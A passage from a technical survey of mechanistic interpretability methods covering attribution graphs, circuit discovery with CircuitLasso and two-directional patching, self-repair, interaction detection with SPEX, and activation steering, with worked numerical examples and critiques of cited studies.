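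The graphs also normally omit inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to find what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented name can reveal them. Error nodes can also hide the causes of a response. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

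A cross-layer feature can also make a computation's path through the layers look shorter than it is. For a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it omits the chain, which an operator might want to interrupt halfway.

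Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, estimates that about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight, and recommends using the graphs for exploration rather than for processing prompts in bulk. The person reading the graph judges whether an insight is satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure how often a graph is right.

The tools have since become widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws graphs for open-weight models and lets users set features to chosen values. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic also extended the graphs to attention. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that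 is attending and one at the position it might attend to. This addresses the gap in the box example but greatly increases the number of possible links.

### Estimating links from recordings

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but an operator usually wants links between features that hold across many prompts. A transcoder's weights do not change with the prompt, so one could read general links directly from them. However, Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect in practice. Weighting the links by how often the features were active together made them more interpretable.

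CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues developed, skips the weights and estimates links from recorded activations alone. It predicts each later component from the earlier ones and penalises every link it uses. If X holds the activations of all components, with one column per prompt, and A[i, j] is the link from component i to component j, the method solves

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

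The first term is the prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all links, which drives weak ones to exactly zero. The method also fixes A[i, j] at zero unless i comes before j in the network's order of computation, because otherwise every component could predict itself perfectly. This rule also prevents loops and sets the direction of every link, so the direction never has to be inferred from the data.

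For SAE features, the method fits a separate regression for each pair of layers. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 32,768 features, so there are about 1.07 billion possible links between two layers. The regression for a single target has 32,768 candidate sources but only 8,551 sentences to learn from. Many different sets of links could fit this data perfectly, so the set the method selects depends largely on the penalty.

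CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass, but the regression has its own cost. For L locations of width d and M prompts, the cost grows with M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε), where ε is the permitted distance from the best solution. If prompts are short compared with d, the method is guaranteed to be cheaper than EAP-IG when the number of tokens exceeds

L(L − 1) / (24 · S · (2 + f) · √ε),

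where S is the number of layers and f is how much wider the MLPs are than the residual stream. For the hypothetical 32-layer model, with 64 locations, f = 4 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is about 88 tokens. The box prompt has about fifteen. The formula ignores constant factors, and the method may well be faster on short prompts too, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The tests used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. The researchers counted wrongly added edges and missed edges in 16 synthetic tasks and the task with Mary and John.

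| Method | Average number of wrong edges, 17 tasks | Seconds per task | True edges found, 16 synthetic tasks | Reported edges that were true, 16 synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 30% | 51% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 | 49% | 85% |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 40% | 71% |

Yin and colleagues describe this as similar accuracy with much less computation. A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors, 2.84 on average, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. On the synthetic tasks, linear CircuitLasso matched EAP-IG's average error in twelve cases and did worse in the other four.

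However, the benchmark is not very difficult, because nine of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two edges. A method that always returned an empty graph would average 3.31 errors across the 16 tasks, while CircuitLasso averages 2.35, EAP-IG 2.13 and EAP 3.08. In three tasks, CircuitLasso made more errors than the empty graph would have. The speed advantage is clear, but both methods, though equally accurate here, miss at least half of the true edges.

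### Shared causes and missing parents

Yin and colleagues claim to recover a "dependency skeleton", a rough map of which components influence which others, but they don't claim that the links are causal effects. Saying that one component influences another still implies something about what would happen under an intervention, and recordings of normal runs are not enough to determine that.

Suppose an earlier variable Z has a variance of 1, and a feature X equals Z plus an independent fluctuation with a variance of 0.25. In one network, a later feature Y copies Z. Regressing Y on X, with Z left out, gives a slope of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, although changing X would not change Y. In a second network, Y equals X − Z. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, but the same regression gives a slope of only 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. A penalty that removes weak links would keep the false link in the first network and could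 remove the real one in the second. This contradicts Yin and colleagues' view that the penalty leaves a conservative map of the strongest dependencies.

Including Z in the regression would solve both problems. This may be possible because the residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers, so the SAE at the preceding layer may have a feature for Z. But the SAE may lack such a feature, since its reconstruction error contains information that none of its features represent.

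CircuitLasso produced a link in GPT-2 that looks false, connecting a layer 11 feature for "hunger" or "thirst" to a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues attribute the link to sentences in which the two occur together, such as "He said that himself was hungry." They also averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, which probably contributed. The two features fire on different words, but the average shows only that both occurred, not where.

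Ablations don't settle which links between features are real. Yin and colleagues removed whole features from GPT-2 and found that their circuits did about as well as those from an intervention-based method. They removed single links only in their regression model, so that test shows what the regression relies on, not what GPT-2 does.

A modest number of interventions could check the links in the network itself.

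1. Draw 300 of the reported links at random. Draw a second sample from pairs of features for which the regression found no link.
2. For each pair, choose 20 prompts on which the source feature is active. Set the source to zero, run the computation up to the target's layer, and record the change in the target.
3. Repeat this with another source feature from the same layer, scaled so that removing it changes the activation by the same length.
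4. Count a link as confirmed if the target moves in the predicted direction and clearly more than in the control.

For the first sample, this takes 12,000 partial runs, or about two minutes at a hundred runs a second. The results estimate the share of links that are real to within about six percentage points. The second sample roughly indicates how many links the regression missed. An operator who plans to rely on a route should also test every link on it.

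The control in the third step comes from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026). They predicted from the weights which token each SAE feature promotes and then removed the feature. This changed the token's logit more than removing a matched feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

Patterns of joint activity can still be a good starting point. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) linked SAE features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations across the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. The links formed groups, such as one for China and one for capital cities. Ablating the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group made the model answer questions about China with facts about Nigeria. Swapping countries this way succeeded 96% of the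 time, and swapping the kind of fact succeeded 93% of the time. The corresponding figures for changing the form of verbs were only 48% and 23%. Only the interventions revealed that the groups found from correlations were much less useful for the verb task. Because the interventions tested whole groups, they provide little evidence about the links within them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Even correct edges between features don't determine what happens if an operator removes one. Suppose a feature receives two edges that each contribute 1 to its input. Either edge is enough to keep the feature active if its threshold is 0.5, but it needs both if its threshold is 1.5. An attribution graph would show the same two edges in both cases.

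Heads A and B from the search for circuits, either of which can supply the colour of Box A, show how to measure such a joint effect. Suppose that the logit difference between "blue" and "green" is 4 with both intact. Ablating either head leaves it at 4, and ablating both reduces it to 0. The interaction between them is

I = y(both intact) − y(A ablated) − y(B ablated) + y(both ablated) = 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4.

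If their effects simply added up, I would be zero.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways inputs can combine. It illustrates them with a toy network in which two heads feed one unit, whose outputs are shown below.

| Gate | Both heads intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction | Patching that finds both edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
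| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Corrupted into clean |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Clean into corrupted |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Either |

Corrupting one edge in a clean run breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate. Restoring one edge in a corrupted run turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate. Most methods for finding circuits only corrupt edges in clean runs, so they miss edges of OR gates. ACDC and learned masks keep only one of an OR gate's two edges, as with heads A and B, and attribution patching finds neither.

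Chen and colleagues address this by patching in both directions. Edges that appear only when corrupting the clean run belong to AND gates, edges that appear only when restoring the corrupted run belong to OR gates, and edges that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. This roughly doubles the work but doesn't require testing combinations.

Researchers tested two-directional patching with ACDC, EAP and edge pruning on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with one-directional patching. The circuits also varied less across 30 searches with different random seeds. On the prompts about Mary and John, pairs of 5,000-edge circuits from edge pruning differed by about 510 fewer edges on average when the search used two-directional patching. With EAP, whose circuits already vary little, the reduction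 was only about 15 edges.

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the circuits were not generally more faithful, because one edge of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the model's output.

The classification depends on the cut-off for including an edge in a circuit. An edge that barely makes it into one circuit and barely misses the other looks like part of an AND or OR gate, even if its effect simply adds to those of neighbouring edges. To reduce such errors, Chen and colleagues compare circuits with equal numbers of edges, but this is an assumption that worked acceptably in their tests, not a general rule.

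Whether a gate is called AND or OR also depends on which prompt counts as clean. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts swaps the two directions of patching, so every AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa. For two box prompts with the colours swapped, either could equally be treated as the clean one. A pair of heads may therefore form an OR gate for moving the answer away from "blue" and an AND gate for moving it towards "blue". An operator should specify the intended change before asking which kind of gate is involved.

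In the circuit for Mary and John, OR gates mostly combined heads that earlier research had assigned the same function, while AND gates combined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates contain spare copies, but the evidence comes from inspecting one well-known circuit in a small model.

### Self-repair

Two heads can back each other up without changing what they do, as in the OR example. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network respond to an ablation and make up for some of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found this in 2023 when they removed attention layers from a language model. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They found self-repair in every family, but it was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

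Some self-repair happens without a backup head. Suppose the final residual stream is (6, 8), the model divides it by its length, 10, and the first number gives the right answer's score, 0.6. Ablating a head that contributed (2, 2) leaves (4, 6), which has a length of 7.21, so the score falls to 0.555. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.4. In this invented example, the smaller divisor offsets 77% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair. They also identified small sets of neurons that normally lower the right answer's score but lower it less when the head is ablated.

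Attribution graphs keep the divisors and the attention weights fixed, so they cannot show repair through either. To distinguish repair from duplication, an operator can ablate head A and record the output of head B. If B's output shifts toward the old answer, B has responded to the loss. If B's output stays the same, the two heads probably feed a part of the network that needs only one of them. Ablating A again while holding B at its normal output shows how much of the behaviour B's response had preserved.

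### Finding joint effects without testing every combination

The hypothetical model with 1,056 components has 557,040 pairs. At a hundred runs a second, ablating each pair on one prompt takes about an hour and a half. Ablating all 196 million groups of three would take 23 days, but testing only pairs would miss three heads that can all replace one another, because their effect appears only when all three are ablated.

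Random joint ablations use each run to test many combinations at once. An experimenter ablates a random half of the components, records the output, and repeats this with new random halves. Let s be 1 for an intact component and −1 for an ablated one. Any pattern of outputs can then be written as

f(s) = Σ c(S) · Πᵢ sᵢ,

where the sum runs over all groups S of components and the product over the members i of each group. For the two heads in the OR example, the formula is 3 + s(A) + s(B) − s(A)s(B). It gives 4 if at least one head is intact and 0 otherwise. The last term is the interaction.

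To estimate the coefficient of a pair, the experimenter subtracts the average output from each run's output, multiplies the result by s(A)s(B) and averages over the runs. The same runs can be used for every pair. Suppose all the other components make the output vary with a standard deviation of 10. With 5,000 runs, an estimated coefficient has a random error of about 10 / √5,000 = 0.14. The true coefficient of −1 is about seven times this error in magnitude, while the largest estimate arising by chance among half a million unrelated pairs would typically be about five times the error. So 5,000 runs, which take less than a minute, would be enough to find this pair.

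This works only if large interactions are rare, because each interaction adds to the variation in the output and makes the others harder to detect. The calculation also still requires a separate average for every group, and there are 51 billion groups of four.

SPEX (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) finds the large coefficients without going through every group of components. It assumes that few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few components.

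1. It chooses patterns of ablations that make the coefficients add up in a limited number of bins. Because large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one.
2. It repeats each pattern with selected components switched from intact to ablated or back. Each switch changes the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which components belong to its group.
3. The sequence of signs identifies the group. Without noise, eleven switches would be enough to pick out a single component from 1,056, because eleven yes-or-no answers distinguish 2,048 cases. For larger groups and noisy outputs, SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers messages from a noisy radio signal.
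4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins. This leaves more bins with a single coefficient, so it can repeat the search.

Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. Kang and colleagues mostly applied it to the words of a prompt rather than to internal components. SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

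ProxySPEX, from the same group later in 2025, needs about a tenth as many. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from the list of ablated inputs, then reads the interactions from the trees. It can use fewer because it also assumes that the members of an important group usually have effects in smaller groups or alone. The OR example fits this assumption, since s(A) and s(B) also have their own coefficients. Butler and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in a question-answering task and found interactions within and between layers.

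The second assumption fails if the output depends only on whether two heads are in the same state. Suppose the heads cancel each other, so the model works if both are intact or both are ablated but fails if only one is ablated. When the other components are ablated at random, neither head has any effect on average, so there is no basis for a decision tree that adds one head at a time to start with either. SPEX could still find this pair because it doesn't rely on smaller groups having effects.

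Both methods have a practical problem when the inputs are parts of a network. Ablating half of the components may destroy the behaviour in every run, leaving no information about interactions in the outputs. Ablating only 5% keeps more of the network working, but both members of any given pair are then ablated together in only one run out of 400, or about twelve runs in 5,000. Restricting the search to a few dozen heads that other methods have already identified makes the problem easier, but it can exclude the spare heads that single ablations miss.

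The coefficients are also averages over networks with many parts missing. An operator will usually change an otherwise intact network, where the same pair may interact differently. For each pair found this way, four runs with the rest of the network intact are enough to calculate I directly on a given prompt.

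## Turning measured effects into steering

An operator who knows what a feature does to the output must still choose which direction to push the model's activations, at which layers and token positions, how strongly, and whether to adjust the push while the model writes. Shafran and Geva derive a formula that connects these choices by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

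Suppose the operator wants to make the next token more likely to express a concept, such as "green". Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the concept's probability is P = Σ rᵢpᵢ.

The later layers turn a push αv into a change in the logits, Δz. For a small push, Δz ≈ αJv, where the Jacobian J holds the slope of every logit with respect to every number in the activation. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities. Its slopes are

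∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(1[i = j] − pⱼ),

so the probability of token i changes by

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ).

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, in which likely tokens count for more. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

ΔP ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢΔzᵢ − (Σ pᵢrᵢ)(Σ pⱼΔzⱼ).

This is the covariance between r and Δz over tokens drawn with probabilities p. A covariance equals two standard deviations times a correlation, so

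ΔP ≈ α · σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv).

- σₚ(Jv) is the capacity, which measures how much a step along v changes the output in any way at all. It is zero if every logit shifts by the same amount.
- σₚ(r) is the responsiveness, which measures how easily the concept's probability can move in this context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50%, but only 0.1 when P is 99% and 0.03 when P is 0.1%.
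- Corrₚ(r, Jv) is the alignment, which lies between −1 and 1 and measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over the others.

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 20%, "blue" 70% and "red" 10%, and a push raises the logits of "green" and "red" by 1. The capacity is 0.46, the responsiveness 0.40 and the alignment 0.76, so the formula predicts that "green" gains 14 percentage points. The exact gain is 16. If the push instead raises the logit of "green" by 1 and that of "blue" by 2, the alignment is −0.45, and the probability of "green" falls by 11 points even though its logit rises as much as before.

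Capacity also determines the side effect on the same prompt. For a small push, the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities is about α²σₚ(Jv)²/2. If the operator allows a divergence of ε, the push can be hard enough to make ασₚ(Jv) equal to √(2ε), and the gain is

ΔP ≈ √(2ε) · σₚ(r) · Corrₚ(r, Jv).

Capacity no longer appears in the formula. A direction with low capacity needs a harder push, but it then achieves as much as any other direction with the same alignment. Pushing harder to make up for low responsiveness or low alignment causes a larger side effect. This holds only while the slopes stay roughly constant, and they may change under the hard push that a low-capacity direction needs.

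### The three factors in real models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted the directions that matter using the matrix G = JᵀFJ, where F holds the slopes of the softmax. The capacity along v is √(vᵀGv), and the eigenvalues λ of G show how the output's sensitivity is distributed over directions. The effective number of directions is (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals 10 when ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

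The median ranged from 23 (Qwen) to 47 (Llama), or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than probes. In principle, they could have far more. If all the sensitivity were spread equally over 25 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B, a vector entirely within those 25 would have about 12 times the capacity of a random one (√(3,584 / 25)).

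To measure responsiveness, the researchers steered with increasing strength and recorded which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already in the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random directions gave similar results, so the context seems to impose this limit. The limit is loose, though, because 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, and these usually hold nearly all the probability before steering.

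Alignment varied most with context. The researchers calculated the direction that would best promote a concept at a given activation,

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr,

where λ is now a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Low cosines alone could mean that many different directions work equally well, so the researchers also tried out each direction in other contexts. On average it had less than 10% of the alignment of the local best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

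These figures limit what any fixed steering vector can do. If a concept's best directions in many contexts have an average pairwise cosine of 0.2, no single vector's average cosine with them can exceed √0.2, or about 0.45.

In the main experiment, Shafran and Geva steered with mean-difference vectors on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept gained 84% less probability when only capacity was low and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, steering made the concept less likely. This reversal follows almost by definition if the lowest quarter contains negative correlations, but the experiment used real pushes, so it also shows that the formula predicts their direction reasonably well. An operator can calculate the factors for a sample of prompts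 to find out why a vector fails before trying others.

### Choosing the direction

A probe often steers worse than the mean difference because its weights correct for correlations unrelated to the output. Shafran and Geva address this by training causal probes.

1. Compute G for the activations in the training texts, with respect to the current output and up to seven later ones, and average the results.
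2. Take the leading eigenvectors of the average, up to 128 of them. They span the subspace to which the output is most sensitive.
3. Train an ordinary linear probe on labelled texts, and project its weights back onto this subspace after every step.

They tested each direction by steering completions of 16 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is". A language model scored the completions for the concept and for fluency, and they chose the steering strength on some openings and tested it on others. Causal probes improved the median steering score over ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Causal probes detected the concept with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

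Because the researchers tuned the strength for each direction, greater capacity alone doesn't explain the gain. The discarded part of the probe may have little effect in a small push but distort the activation in a large one. The retrained probe may also be better aligned. Still, causal probes often only matched the mean difference, so they are most useful to someone who wants one direction for both detection and steering.

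To steer with SAE features, the operator selects a direction from a dictionary instead of computing a new one. Operators usually select features by the texts that activate them, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes selecting them by their effect on the output. It distinguishes input features, whose activity reflects the model's recent input, from output features, which recognisably change its output.

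One of their input features is active on words like "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". When they amplified a feature with a high output score, the model produced fluent text about the feature's concept. The output score measures whether amplifying a feature makes the tokens that its direction should promote likely. Computing it takes one forward pass per feature and requires no examples of the concept. Few features scored high on both the input and output measures. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to supervised methods.

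The score measures only the effect on the next token, so it can miss features that act indirectly. In the box prompt, a feature for "the question is about the first box" might not promote any particular word, but changing it could still change the answer. Shafran and Geva extend their formula to such cases by adding up the effects on several later tokens.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering across several tasks and methods. It attributes part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features, so the top few may cover only part of the concept. It proposes adding features whose directions resemble a probe's, since these tended to steer about equally well. Resemblance to a probe is weak evidence of an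 effect on the output, so an operator should still check the added features by intervening on them.

Another way to use the later layers is to average their slopes over many contexts, which gives a direction for each word that tends to make the model produce it now or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published this method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. They used it to look for concepts that a model could put into words but had not yet written. They found a small, changing set of words that named what the model was working on. These words were neither copies of the prompt nor predictions of the next token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to thoughts that a person is aware of and can describe.

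Averaging keeps the part of a word's effect that is consistent across contexts and cancels the rest. It may leave little in early layers, because the best local directions there are nearly perpendicular to one another. In August 2026, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda proposed a variant intended to be more faithful in those layers. An averaged direction is convenient for steering because it needs no labelled texts, but it has the same limit as any other fixed vector.

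### Following a curve

A straight push can also fail when the activations for a concept lie on a curve. Suppose a model represents the twelve months as points on a circle. A straight push from January towards July moves the activation through the centre, which is equally far from every month and so doesn't represent any particular one. A path along the circle would instead pass through April.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steer along such curves. They use the model's Jacobian to find the path through the activations that corresponds to a smooth change in the output. Their main finding is that distances along the activation curve match distances between the output distributions those activations produce. Equal steps along the curve should therefore change the behaviour by roughly equal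 amounts, which helps an operator who wants an intermediate result rather than an extreme.

The match held for tasks the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, as well as for concepts it already knew. This makes it less likely that the geometry only reflects statistics of the training text. The approach seems best suited to concepts with a natural order, such as dates, sizes or degrees of certainty. For a concept such as refusal, an operator would first have to find out whether there are meaningful points between refusing and complying.

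### Choosing the place

In the box prompt, pushing "green" had a larger effect at the earlier word "green" than at the final position because the alignment was 0.88 there and only 0.14 at the final position. Responsiveness was the same because both pushes affected the same prediction. The alignment was about six times higher at the word "green", but the effect was only 3.2 times larger, which implies that the final position had about twice the capacity. Shafran and Geva describe the final position's capacity as more than three times that of earlier positions, but they may be referring to a typical earlier position.

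The best place by this measure may not be the best place for the operator's purpose. The word "green" in the prompt gives the colour of Box B, but the question is about Box A. A push at "green" might make the model more likely to copy Box B's colour without changing the colour it assigns to Box A. Asking the model whether Box A is the same colour as grass could distinguish copying from a change in the assigned colour.

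Shafran and Geva also used the formula to choose positions automatically. Before each new token, they calculated how much a push at every earlier position would promote the concept, then steered only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, this scored better than steering a random quarter, and the average improvement was 44%. Steering the quarter with the lowest predicted effect scored 15.5% worse than random.

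The method needs a backward pass for every token the model outputs, which makes generation considerably slower. The comparison also leaves out steering every position, the most common practice. The results show that the formula can rank positions, but not that choosing among them is worth the extra computation.

### Setting the strength and adjusting it

Most studies choose the strength by trying a range of values, and the formula for the KL divergence can narrow that range. If a direction has a capacity of 0.05 on a typical neutral prompt and the operator allows a divergence of 0.02, the first value to try is α = √0.04 / 0.05 = 4. Shafran and Geva tested the formula on random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely followed the actual one.

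Engineers who control machines rarely fix the strength of a correction in advance. They measure the error, the gap between the desired and the actual state, and base the correction on it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the sequence of layers. Its error e(k) is the mean difference at layer k, which is the average activation for prompts with the desired behaviour minus the average for the prompts to be steered.

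From this point of view, ordinary steering is proportional control, because its correction is a constant times the current error. Such a controller leaves a permanent error if something keeps disturbing the system. For example, if each layer removes half of the current error but adds 1 unit of new error, the error settles at 2, where each layer removes as much as it adds. Raising the constant would reduce the remaining error but make the system more likely to oscillate.

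The remedy is a PID controller, which has two more terms:

u(k) = Kₚe(k) + Kᵢ Σⱼ≤ₖ e(j) + K_d(e(k) − e(k−1)).

The middle term, the integral, adds up past errors. It grows until the error disappears, and then supplies the constant correction that offsets the disturbance. In the example, adding an integral term with Kᵢ = 0.1 brings the error to zero once the sum has reached 10. The integral term can push the activation past the target, so the last term, the derivative, reduces the correction when the error is shrinking fast.

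In a random network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B, Nguyen and colleagues tracked the part of the error that still pointed in its original direction. With proportional control, this part settled above zero. With the integral term added, it overshot and then came close to zero, and with all three terms the overshoot was much smaller. They report that the method consistently outperforms earlier ones at reducing toxic language, making models answer harmful requests, and controlling the style of images. The language models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

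A zero error means only that the average steered activation matches the average for the target prompts. If the two groups of prompts differ in some other way, the controller will reproduce that difference more accurately too. This is a serious risk for behaviours where the mean difference points the wrong way, as it did for questions about invented places.

The controller also takes its errors from averages over a training set, so the resulting vectors don't respond to the text the model is writing. Adjusting the steering strength during generation would require measuring the behaviour in the unfinished answer. For example, an operator could run a probe on each new token and reduce the strength once the concept has appeared. The probe would have to stay accurate on activations that steering has already changed.

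### Whether knowing the location helps

So far, the operator has chosen where to push by estimating what the push would do. A possible shortcut is to find where the model carries out a behaviour and intervene there. The best-known test of this idea concerns editing, which permanently changes a model's weights to change its answer about one fact.

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, an early form of activation patching. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the vectors of the words "The Space Needle", and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". In GPT-2 XL, restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the subject had the strongest effect. They concluded that these MLPs look up facts about the subject.

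Their editing method, ROME, builds on this conclusion. It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, the MLP's inner vector for the subject, into a value Wk that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To change the fact, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and stores it with the update

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, and C keeps the change small for keys that occur often. ROME could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when a question used different wording. Many readers took this as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

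Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023. For each fact, they compared the size of the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit worked at the same layer. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the layer's number predicted success far better than the tracing result did. They also tried several variants of the editing task. Tracing helped somewhat to predict success in one, where the edit had to restore the original answer despite noise on the subject, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

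One reason may be the tracing method itself, since Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers almost disappears when tracing replaces tokens instead of adding noise. But even knowing exactly where the model stores a fact might not help, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose an MLP in layer 16 contributes 5 units towards "Seattle". An edit in layer 10 that contributes 8 units towards "Rome" can still change the answer, as long as later layers pass that contribution on. Tracing measures which activations carry the old answer, but an edit's success depends on where a new answer can be introduced.

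Knowing where the model uses information rules out some places to steer. If no head after layer 20 takes information from the word "blue" in the box prompt, a push at that word in layer 25 can't affect the answer. In the remaining layers, the operator still has to measure the effect of the planned change.

### The actionability audit

Newer tests address the same question for circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that finds circuits and uses them to change a model. It also reports part of a larger audit, *Faithfulness is not actionability*, which checks whether more faithful circuits are better guides for changing a model.

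For the pruning test, they ranked the heads and MLP parts of Llama 3.2 3B by importance in several ways and removed the lowest 30%. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 11 before pruning.

| Basis of the ranking | Accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of each weight on the loss (Taylor) | 103% | 94 |
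| Learned mask (IBCircuit) | 99% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 93% | 56 |
| EAP | 87% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57% | 36 |
| Random | 52% | 340,000 |
| Splitting activations into relevant and irrelevant parts (CD-T) | 50% | 1,407 |
| Size of the weights | 50% | 3,335 |

Circuits could guide pruning well, but their faithfulness did not reliably predict which ones would. Across ten rankings, those with higher faithfulness under patching tended to keep less accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of −0.78. On other tasks in the audit, the correlation was positive.

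The percentages are easy to misread because the full model answered only 75.5% of the questions correctly and about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would keep 82% of the original accuracy, and one that always answered "no" would keep 50%. The scores of 50% therefore probably come from models that always answer "no", and EAP's 87% is barely better than always answering "yes". Part of the correlation may reflect which answer a damaged model gives by default. This could also explain why EAP-IG kept so little accuracy despite having the lowest perplexity in the table.

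Seth and colleagues found a different pattern when they stored most of the model's weights at lower precision and used the rankings to choose which parts to keep at higher precision. A ranking's faithfulness under ablation predicted how much accuracy the model retained, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across nine rankings, but its faithfulness under patching did not. This may be because rounding errors damage a component somewhat like ablation does.

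In a third test, they fine-tuned only the 30% of weights ranked most important. Across 16 combinations of ranking and model, this was no better on average than fine-tuning a random 30%. Both left the model's general language ability closer to the original than full fine-tuning did, so the benefit came from changing fewer weights rather than choosing the right ones.

Seth and colleagues conclude that a circuit's value depends on its use, and they recommend measuring the result of each intervention directly. The evidence supports this, although the intervention tests used a single random seed and the pruning figures come from one model and one task.

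None of these tests involved steering. CircuitKIT can add mean differences at a circuit's highest-scoring heads, but the published studies do not compare this with steering elsewhere. A fair comparison would be to steer the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, at a strength that gives the same KL divergence on neutral text. Repeating the comparison with circuits found from different samples of prompts would show whether any advantage comes from the circuit or from one lucky selection.

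## Checking that a causal finding is real and will hold

Suppose an operator reports that one attention head controls which colour a model names, and plans to steer the model through that head. A reviewer can save work by starting with checks that need only the operator's existing results, then moving on to those that need new runs. The last check is on how the operator words the finding. The first is whether the effect arose by chance, because a chance effect won't carry over to new prompts.

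### Chance

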